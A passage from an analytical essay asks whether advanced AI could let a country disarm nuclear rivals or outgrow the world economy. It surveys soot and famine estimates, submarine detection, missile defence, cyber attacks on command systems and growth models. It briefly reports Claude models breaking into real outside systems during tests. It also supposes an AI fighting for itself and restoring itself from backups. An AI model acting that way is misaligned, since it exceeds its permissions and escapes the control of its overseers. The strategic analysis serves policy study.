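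| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first two scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan, and the third is a war between the United States and Russia and their allies. In the smallest war, nearly ten times as many people starve as die in the attacks.

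The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2018) simulated the fires after a small war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the climate changed little. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulation used an area with too little to burn and ended too early. Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2020) found that the effect on the climate depended heavily on the amount of fuel. In their model, smoke from lightly built suburbs stayed low, but smoke from dense city centers could rise high enough to cool the planet.

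There is little direct evidence. The atomic bombs dropped in 1945 caused a firestorm in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 reached the stratosphere and climbed higher as the sun warmed it, which supports one important step in Xia and colleagues' argument, though their scenarios involve far more soot. The American National Academies reviewed the subject in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found large gaps in knowledge at nearly every step, from how cities burn to how people would respond to food shortages. The table is therefore better evidence that a famine is possible than of how many people it would kill.

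Very little of this applies to the first attack if it avoids cities. The new Chinese silo fields are in deserts, where almost nothing can burn. Russian bases have more forest and towns around them, but a few hundred airbursts over the bases would still produce far less soot than the same number over cities.

Retaliation could still kill many people, because a country with only a few surviving weapons would probably use them on cities. The forty warheads in the *American Affairs* example have a combined yield of 12 megatons, almost the same as the 250 weapons in the middle row of the table. They would probably produce less soot, since American cities are more spread out than Indian and Pakistani ones. But if they put even 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and Xia and colleagues are right about the harvests, about 255 million people would starve. That is more than the 212 million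 whom the Joint Chiefs expected SIOP-62 to kill in the Soviet Union and China together.

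## Could advanced AI cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent without mass killing?

A handful of surviving weapons could kill millions of people, so an attacker who wants a first strike with a low death toll has to find every weapon or stop the ones it misses. Several writers expect advanced AI to make this possible. As of late 2026, no country can do this to China or Russia, and both can protect a few weapons more cheaply than an attacker can reach them. The case that AI could make such a strike possible is stronger when the rival has no advanced AI of its own and falls further behind every year.

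### The claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of weapons progress into less than ten years. He thinks a country with a lead of a couple of years could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival fired them. In his scenario, better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would sneak across the border and sabotage the rival's weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

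Aschenbrenner's main comparison is with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq, by his figures, lost between 20,000 and 50,000. When he writes that a leader in superintelligence could obliterate a rival's forces "without taking significant casualties", he means the leader's own casualties. He also cites an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders stopped about 99 percent. If the roughly three that got through had been nuclear, they could have destroyed Israel's largest cities.

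Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two kinds of advantage that a "superweapon" designed with AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a country could wreck a rival's infrastructure or defeat its army but would still have to fear its nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear them, and its rivals would be at its mercy. The paper mentions a transparent ocean in which submarines could be found, a way to pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile defense that prevents retaliation, but it doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. It compares a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, though nearly all of Cortés's soldiers were local allies and the Aztecs could not strike Spain.

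*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first country to build human-level AI could completely dominate the countries that lose the race. The losers' nuclear weapons are the most obvious reason to doubt that it could.

The most detailed scenario, from the blogger Pimpale (2026) in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, doesn't require superintelligence. Pimpale assumes that by the mid-2030s AI does almost all routine office work and most programming, and speeds up hardware design, so that a rich country could afford satellites and interceptors that are too expensive now. The attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most bombers, mobile launchers and submarines are at known bases. New sensors would have to find only the few submarines at sea, and missile defenses would intercept any missiles the strike missed. Because each part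 can make up for failures in the others, none has to be perfect, which makes the scenario harder to dismiss than one that depends on a single weapon.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker would need to locate every missile submarine at sea at the same time and track them all until its weapons arrived. Half an hour after the last sighting, a submarine moving at 20 kilometers an hour can be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometers. The attacker would therefore need a hunter close to each submarine or many warheads to cover the water around it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, points out that using many warheads would be especially hard for China, which has only about 600.

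The tracking would also have to be almost flawless. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of six submarines, it would have a 26 percent chance of missing at least one, and a single Russian Borei submarine can carry 96 warheads.

Forecasts of how well AI will detect submarines differ widely. In 2025 City St George's, a university in London, published an article predicting that by the 2030s the oceans might be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar. Ships, aircraft and drone vessels would combine their readings to locate submarines, and fiber-optic cables on the seabed might also serve as microphones. The article, which UK Defence Journal also carried, calls this technically ambitious for now.

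Bruce Jones and David Victor take the opposite view in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), arguing that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so underwater drones can't share what they detect the way drones in the air can. Jones also told Newsweek that physics limits how far, how fast and how much anyone can communicate with such a drone. The drones have also been slow to build. The Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years late, according to O'Connor's *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026).

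AI is more useful for picking out a submarine's faint sound from the noise of the sea. The US Navy tried an AI sonar system against submarines during a multinational exercise in the Pacific (Peck 2026, *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*). Better listening makes each sensor more valuable, but a country would still have to build the sensors and spread them across whole oceans. Jones and Victor's conclusion is more convincing for the next few years than for the 2030s, and they qualify it themselves with "for now".

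Navies can practice following a rival's submarines in peacetime, as the United States did during the Cold War, but they cannot practice sinking them all at once. A rival that noticed all its submarines being followed would probably send more to sea.

Missile trucks are easier to find than submarines because satellites can see them. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI, combined with phone hacking, drones and sensors in space, can now track moving targets that used to be safe, including submarines and many missiles. Bracken compares this to car insurers that track customers through a phone app and learn to recognize who is driving from how they drive. The comparison fits leaders and truck crews better than submarines, since a driver carries the phone voluntarily and stays within range of the network. Pimpale expects satellites and image analysis to find most mobile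 launchers even after they leave their bases, but says a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

Aschenbrenner's tiny drones would have to work and stay secret. If a million crossed the border and each had a one-in-a-million chance of discovery, the rival would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. A rival that found one could disperse its forces, and the attacker would then lose most of the easy targets a peacetime strike depends on.

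### Stopping the missiles that survive

In Pimpale's scenario, missile defense makes the rest of the plan viable because it only has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. Even that would be very difficult. The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

With interceptors of that quality, a defender would have to fire eight at each of 30 warheads, or 240 in all, to have a 95 percent chance of stopping all 30. CSIS thinks China might have about 30 warheads left after an American strike. If China added nine convincing decoys for every warhead, the defender would need 2,400 interceptors. Firing eight at each of the 96 warheads from one Borei submarine would take 768 interceptors and still leave a 15 percent chance that at least one warhead got through. As with warheads aimed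 at silos, a flaw shared by all the interceptors would make the result much worse.

Decoys work because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path through space. The defender can avoid the problem by hitting a missile in its first few minutes of flight, before it releases its warheads and decoys. But the interceptor has to be nearby, and interceptors in orbit spend most of their time too far from the launch site. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

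Pimpale proposes about 100,000. If the number needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, these could stop about 60 missiles of that type launched together from one area, and fewer of a type that climbs faster. That might be ample after a successful first strike, but it would be far too few if China launched several hundred missiles from its silos on warning of an attack.

Pimpale thinks AI could bring the cost of such a system within a superpower's normal defense budget. But AI would speed up design more than construction. If design takes half of a ten-year program, doing it instantly still leaves five years of building, launching and trials. Pimpale allows for such delays and estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare the whole attack. The Trump administration estimated that Golden Dome, its planned national missile shield,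 would take three years, which the forum essay considers optimistic.

A rival could expand its arsenal considerably in that time. China's grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, and at that pace it would gain another 160 to 400 in two to five years. The rival would know it had to hurry, because nobody can launch tens of thousands of interceptors unnoticed. The builder could test the defense against its own missiles, but not against decoys and tactics the rival had kept secret. If the defense failed in a real attack, the builder could lose several cities.

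### Interfering with command and control

An attacker might instead keep the rival from giving the order to fire. To launch on warning, a country needs sensors to detect the attack, leaders to receive the report and decide, and crews to receive the order. Delaying any of these steps might leave the missiles in their silos when the attacker's warheads arrive. Cyberattacks require little manufacturing, so AI could help with them sooner than with satellites or interceptors. Pimpale thinks AI could help most directly with this part of the plan, but also that no part is harder to guarantee.

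By late 2026 AI systems were capable hackers. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, though it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were meant to be simulations. AI could also attack cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Claude and one researcher had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, after 60 hours of work.

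The models reached those outside systems through the internet, and HAWK was a published design. Nuclear command systems, however, are secret and largely cut off from outside networks. The political scientist James Fearon expects governments to isolate these systems more strictly as the threat grows ("One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

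Some orders still have to travel by radio, and Fearon suggests protecting them with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. The attack on HAWK is a reason to worry about the encryption but not the tables. If the sender and receiver keep a list of truly random numbers secret and use each number only once, no computer, however intelligent, can read the message.

AI can also repair software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon is already integrating AI into the cybersecurity of its nuclear command systems.

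Even a completely successful cyberattack would leave the missiles, bombs and crews in place. Technicians would eventually restore communications, so Fearon thinks the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then. Some crews might fire without new orders. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. Russia reportedly still has a Soviet-era system, Perimeter, that can pass launch authority down the ranks if an attack cuts off the leaders.

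In 2022, North Korea announced that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. A partly successful cyberattack on a country with that policy could set off the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

Testing is harder here than for sensors or interceptors. An attacker can practice on a copy of the rival's network only if it knows the network well enough to copy it. The Modern War Institute counts more than 250 separate systems in the American network. Probing the real network might give the attempt away, and the rival would then fix the flaw and put its forces on alert.

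### Cheap replies to an expensive attack

The attacker has to deal with every weapon, while the defender needs only a few to survive. Fearon argues that this gives the defender many good replies to any advance in AI, even if it has no advanced AI itself. The replies have weaknesses too:

| Attacker's advance | Defender's replies | Weakness of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors that find submarines | Drones that imitate submarines; patrols in large lakes such as Lake Baikal | A lake is much smaller than an ocean, and the attacker knows where it is |
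| Satellites that follow mobile launchers | Tunnels and decoy trucks | A surprise attack may hit the launchers before they leave their bases |
| Missile defense that lets almost nothing through | More warheads and decoys; missiles that change course; nuclear torpedoes; bombs hidden in the attacker's country | Police could find a hidden bomb, and discovery could start a war |
| Attacks on command networks | Isolated computers; printed codes; orders given to crews in advance | Advance orders make a mistaken launch more likely |

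Russia has already begun to respond in this way with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo that a missile shield in space could not stop. Fearon links the weapon to Russian worries about American missile defense.

Fearon also thinks an attacker could never know its chances of success. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right together in a single attack that nobody could test first. A superintelligent planner could run better simulations, but it would have no data to check them against. Nor can intelligence supply information that doesn't exist yet. For example, if a general chooses between two plans by flipping a coin in private, no computer can determine the choice beforehand.

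Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, makes a stronger claim in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), on which Fearon draws. He argues that no computer could find a whole hidden nuclear force, because it would have to work out which reports from many sensors refer to the same object. There are 3.6 million ways to pair ten reports from one sensor with ten from another. Fast methods exist for two sensors, but nobody knows one that always finds the best match for three or more.

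That goes too far, because results of this kind concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might face an easier case, settle for a good approximation or buy better sensors. Geist is more convincing about deception, because the defender can deliberately make the case hard. Russian and Ukrainian forces have both used large numbers of decoys that look like real equipment to cameras, radar and heat sensors. The Modern War Institute essay describes how AI could do this on a much larger scale, with false images in satellite feeds and underwater drones that copy the behavior of a missile submarine.

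Hendrycks and colleagues list the same idea, a "fog of war machine", as a possible superweapon, and an attacker could also use one to hide its preparations. But the attacker has to see through every deception, because the defender may need only one to work.

All these countermeasures take time, and Fearon concedes that politics and bureaucracy could slow them. Pimpale expects the attacker's better AI to find ways around them faster than the defender can produce new ones. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore argues that the outcome depends on whether the defender has AI too. China probably could keep up, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has far more warheads but can hardly compete in AI, so its deterrent might only delay its decline. The smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

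That ranking seems right over a long period, but it is little help in judging whether a strike would avoid mass killing. Russia's submarines and mobile missiles would remain dangerous for years after its economy had fallen too far behind to catch up. Even a small power could cause a catastrophe with one hidden bomb.

The lead an attacker needs also depends on the losses it would accept. One reader of the forum essay pointed out that an AI fighting for itself could restore its losses from backups and might tolerate losing 99 percent of its own side. The essay's author agreed that AIs and authoritarian governments might attack with a smaller lead than a democracy would need. The attackers who could act earliest are therefore those who care least about limiting deaths.

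### Could AI make deterrents safer?

AI might strengthen nuclear deterrence by improving early warning and so reducing false alarms. According to the Modern War Institute essay, uncertainty could also discourage a first strike, since an attacker who can't tell real weapons from fake ones has less reason to try. But it could also lead to arms racing and more aggressive spying. Geist writes that the consequences of a world dominated by deception are "far from obvious".

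Automating nuclear launch is a riskier way to strengthen a deterrent. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, examine how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A machine programmed to launch removes the risk that a leader may lose the nerve to carry out a threat. It could also retaliate after a country's leaders were killed, so an attacker would gain less by killing them. The danger is that the machine could launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, didn't believe the warning, but an automatic system might have launched in response.

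Even when people make the final decision, AI could affect what they decide. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that faster warfare will leave commanders less time to think, and that people under stress tend to trust confident machine output over their own judgment. He also worries that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear response. His example is an Indian attack on such infrastructure during the 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so escalation isn't inevitable, but one case is weak evidence that future attacks would end the same way.

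Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into their conventional forces and nuclear command systems. Three months earlier, Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Pentagon had already used AI to analyze intelligence and plan operations in Iran. Scharre and Depp's account is more specific about the United States, and it suggests that AI may first affect nuclear stability through conventional war.

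In November 2024 China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it. For example, giving an officer three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would technically satisfy the principle.

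### From a disarmed rival to an obedient one

A country that lost all its nuclear weapons would still have its army, its territory and probably its government. Fearon compares great-power war before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Nuclear weapons turned such conflicts into auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country can win if it cares more. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons protect it from invasion, and American pressure has not made it give them up. A successful disarming strike would turn the conflict back into a contest of strength, which the attacker would still have to win.

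The attacker might avoid fighting by making its advantage public. Pimpale suggests that if a country built its sensors and interceptors openly, the rival might see that a nuclear war would be hopeless and give in, perhaps without any deaths, but it would also have more time to protect its weapons. Preparing in secret would give the rival less chance to respond, but would bring no benefit until the country attacked. Pimpale estimates that very accurate weapons with small warheads might reduce civilian deaths in such an attack from millions to tens of thousands, not counting deaths from any retaliation.

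Another problem with an open threat is that the rival would have to believe that a system never used in war would work, and its generals might reasonably think that a few of their missiles would get through. If its leaders refused to give in, the stronger country would have to attack or back down, as it would have under Russell's ultimatum.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests a slower method that leaves the rival's weapons alone. A country with a large lead could demand one concession at a time, none of them worth a nuclear war. It could use its conventional strength, propaganda and deniable attacks on the rival's industry. AI might also help it persuade the rival's leaders directly, though according to the essay this would probably work poorly on leaders who have their own AI advisers.

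Gradual pressure could keep deaths low for a long time, but nobody can tell in advance which demand will provoke a violent response. A leader might tolerate a great deal and then react violently to something minor. Fearon thinks a nuclear state can answer any threat to its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Gradual pressure might therefore win many small concessions but fail when the stronger country demands the weapons themselves.

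## Could a country gain control by economic growth alone?

A country with a large lead in AI might be able to gain control without attacking or threatening anyone. If its economy grew much faster than those of other countries for long enough, they might have too little money and industry to oppose it. This could take a few decades at very high growth rates, or much less if growth kept speeding up. But the leader would have to keep its technology from spreading, and even an enormous economy would not let it give orders to a country with nuclear weapons.

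### How fast a leader could pull away

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output, about the American share today. Its economy is then a third as large as all the others combined. If it grows by 30 percent a year and the others by 3 percent, its size relative to them rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, every year. To become ten times as large as the rest combined, it needs a thirtyfold rise in that ratio, which takes about 15 years. Becoming a hundred times as large takes about 25. Other growth rates give very different results:

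| Leader's yearly growth | Yearly growth elsewhere | Years to equal the rest combined | Years to be 10 times as large | Years to be 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 52 | 87 |
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 | 37 |
| 30% | 3% | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 100% | 3% | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 30% at first, with each doubling taking a fifth less time than the one before | 3% | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 30% | 15% | 9 | 28 | 47 |
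| 30% | 25% | 28 | 87 | 145 |

No large economy has sustained growth of 30 percent a year. The fastest-growing East Asian economies of the late twentieth century managed about 10 percent. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI might make 10 to 20 percent possible. But the consultancy Capital Economics expects AI to add at most 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in the decade after widespread adoption. If the United States grew 1.5 points faster than everyone else for ten years, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to only about 28 percent.

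### Growth that speeds itself up

The most detailed argument that one country's economy could outgrow all others is researcher Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative. A country can't ordinarily turn extra output into extra workers quickly, but it could if AI and robots could do every job. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output, so the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

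He illustrates the process with an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's initial output, t is the number of years, and k is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. Suppose two countries that don't trade have outputs of 150 and 100, and the smaller one starts out growing by 3 percent a year. The larger one therefore starts at 4.5 percent. After 20 years their outputs are 1,500 and 250, and after 22 years they are 15,000 and 294. The larger economy has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller one to about fifty times its size. The equation gives infinite output less than three months later, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits.

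Trade changes the result, because if other countries got the same technology at the same time as the United States, they could trade with one another as a single bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He considers it plausible that the leader in AI would reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from about 1 percent to 8 percent. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of the total.

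The comparison with Britain makes gaining control by growth alone look easier than it would be. Britain's rise took four centuries, and a 1 percent share of the world economy is easier to multiply than a 25 percent share. Britain also conquered a large part of the world during those centuries, so it is a poor example of growth without aggression.

Davidson thinks a bloc of allies is more likely to succeed than one country. By his figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent of world output. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little, but the bloc could still fall below half if one of its larger members kept trading with everyone.

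Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and factories in Taiwan. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden break cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He expects a leader to withdraw from trade gradually or negotiate better terms, though he thinks it might accept a short slowdown if its economy was about to start doubling at least once a year.

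### Whether the technology would spread

In his guest note to KatjaGrace's summary, Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or wartime alliance. An invention is worth more when more people use it, so a small group normally sells or licenses its inventions. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would raise its output to only about $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world economy.

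One reader objected that the team wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, since it could aim to overpower the world's armies or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it rob everyone else.

Christiano expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted that picture but argued that a single project could still get far enough ahead to take over the world. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the entire world as it had been thirty years earlier. For instance, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to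 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead once did.

A project could build such a lead without being more inventive than the rest of the world combined if it used everyone else's published discoveries and kept its own secret. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend largely on people. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology at home, but he thought one company could keep secrets better than a whole economy. He put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

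Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a field produces 10 ideas a year and a project has 30 secret ones, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 100 ideas a year, the others can produce 30 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project now needs 300 secret ideas, which it is unlikely to get if it makes only a small share of the discoveries. Kokotajlo still thought a company that did 30 percent of the important research might keep its lead.

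The correction matters less for countries than for companies, because a major power can fund a large share of the world's research through taxes. Christiano had already agreed that such a power might pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen faster as progress sped up.

Davidson calculated how fast a company would have to grow to overtake the rest of the world. He assumed that it started with $1 trillion worth of factories and equipment, that the rest of the world had $400 trillion, and that its rivals would catch up in AI within nine months. The company would have to double its factories and equipment every month, which would bring them to $512 trillion in that time. He originally expected a doubling to take about a year soon after the arrival of human-level AI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. He later decided that the relevant AI would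 be more advanced than that, which makes faster doubling more plausible, but he still thinks the company would probably fail.

Davidson regards the spread of technology as the most serious objection to his argument as it applies to countries. AI could do the thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. Competing American AI firms would want to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers. The resulting robots would be in Germany, where the government could tax them and local engineers could study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, or if a small group had seized power in the United States.

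Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that human engineers would need months or years to copy a product, by which time it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, bought from China or the United States. Kokotajlo thought that AI six months behind the leader's would still be too slow. Davidson agreed this was plausible while AI was improving at its fastest, but he expected other countries to get equally good AI once progress slowed, perhaps with years of factory building still to come.

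Recent experience mostly supports Davidson. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 model within months of its release, while large factories still take years to build. Kokotajlo would be right if AI let a country multiply its factories several times over before others caught up, but nobody has yet shown that AI can do this.

### Amodei's proposal

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies uses its lead both to overpower its rivals and to win them over. The democracies would build powerful AI quickly, protect their chip supplies, and slow their adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. They would use AI to become militarily superior, and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported their efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining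 adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition.

He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held when the Soviet Union collapsed. In his 2026 essay he was more worried that the leader in AI could use it to build even better AI and become impossible to catch. He wanted democracies to get there first, and again urged them not to sell chips or chip-making equipment to China.

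Amodei's plan requires much more than growth, since military power backs the coalition's offer of access to its technology. Like the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, it makes access to a technology part of a political bargain, but Amodei's coalition would keep its weapons and its lead.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, objects that the plan works only if China can't catch up without Western chips. China already has capable AI companies and may eventually make enough advanced chips itself. The coalition would then have only a short time to use its advantage. Amodei doesn't explain what the coalition should do if China refuses the offer, and Mateusz doubts that the United States would attack.

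Sharing the benefits could also shorten the lead. Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology. India used a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. A coalition could reduce this risk by selling access to AI running on its own computers, but customers could still learn from the results and train their own systems on them.

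Even if a country permanently held the position the United States had in 1991, it would fall well short of world domination. The United States was the only superpower that year, but it didn't govern Russia or China, and both kept their nuclear weapons.

### From a larger economy to control

A country whose economy was a hundred times as large as all others combined could match their total output with 1 percent of its own. It would have extraordinary influence over other countries, because it could easily outspend them on weapons, buy up their companies, or refuse to sell them things they had come to depend on.

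In an exchange that Davidson posted under his essay, the political scientist Sam Winter-Levy argued that a large economic lead still wouldn't give a country control. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would probably also develop the technology to disarm its rivals. That would be a military route to control, even if economic growth paid for it.

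Wealth doesn't guarantee control over countries without nuclear weapons either. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but failed to get the governments it wanted. His most extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and violently resist visitors. Outsiders could easily conquer the island, but not without doing harm they consider morally unacceptable. They also have little to gain there, so the example is weaker evidence of how a determined conqueror would behave.

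Other governments could also seize the leader's property. A country that grows by building factories abroad depends on the host governments to leave them alone, and might have to use force if they didn't. Kokotajlo compared such investments to the railroads, mines and plantations that European colonizers built overseas, often through peaceful trade at first.

An economic lead might not last, either. Once the leader had invented nearly everything worth inventing, its growth would slow and others could catch up. If it had 90 percent of world output and stopped growing, the rest of the world would match its output in about 23 years by growing 10 percent a year. Kokotajlo, who is more confident than Davidson that one country could pull away, thought the leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to stay ahead.

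Davidson discusses the second possibility. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have a practically permanent advantage. If countries claimed space in proportion to their economies, a leader with 90 percent of world output could keep that share after others had caught up in technology. A country with 60 percent would end up with most of space only if early arrivals could shut out latecomers. Other countries might fight to prevent that, but Davidson deliberately leaves military responses out of his analysis. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action against the United States merely because they feared what its AI would make possible.

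### What would happen to everyone else

In the example where the leading country grows by 30 percent a year and the rest of the world by 3 percent, people outside the leading country would not become poorer. After 25 years their combined output would have doubled, while their share of the world's total would have fallen from 75 percent to less than 1 percent. If they could still buy what they needed and govern themselves, many might consider this a good outcome.

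But the leader could outbid other countries for fuel, metals and land, and its robots could replace the workers who make the exports those countries depend on. Capital Economics expects AI's effect on most emerging markets to be negligible or negative for at least the next decade. People inside the leading country could fall behind too. Amodei worries about "geographic inequality", in which Silicon Valley becomes a separate economy and leaves everyone else behind. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) is named after the period when industrial countries became far richer than the rest, and promises that America will lead in AI.

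The most serious harm could come from the measures a leader would need to stay ahead. Amodei says it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched developed countries and did little for poor ones. Output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 3 percent annual growth, sub-Saharan Africa would take more than sixty years to reach China's present level. In what Amodei calls a dream scenario, developing countries grow by 20 percent a year and sub-Saharan Africa gets there within ten. Half of that growth comes from new technologies spreading naturally, and a country trying to outgrow the world would want to prevent that spread.

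People would die if the leader withheld medicines or delayed them for years. A sudden end to trade could kill many more. American output fell by a little over a quarter in the Great Depression. In Davidson's example of a sudden break, output falls by two-thirds everywhere. A fall that large could cause famine in countries where people already spend most of their income on food.

A leading country could avoid much of this harm by giving away medicines, better crops and cheap energy, and restricting only its best chips and robots. But AI that can design medicines can probably also help design robots, so the country would have reason to share the products and keep the AI to itself. Other countries would then depend on the leading country for their health and food, and it could threaten to cut them off.

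## Would rivals let a leader finish?

A country trying to gain control of the world would need years, whether it planned to disarm its rivals or to outgrow them. Pimpale allows two to five years just to prepare a disarming strike with the help of AI. Rivals would see much of the work and would still have their own weapons until it was complete. They could therefore go to war to stop the plan long before its last step, even if that step would harm nobody.

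Bostrom's imaginary button would disarm every other nation without hurting anyone. Suppose it takes three years to build, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that a frightened rival starts a war. The chance of war over the whole period is about 14 percent (1 − 0.95³). If such a war killed 100 million people, the expected death toll from building the button would be about 14 million.

### Why a promise may not be enough

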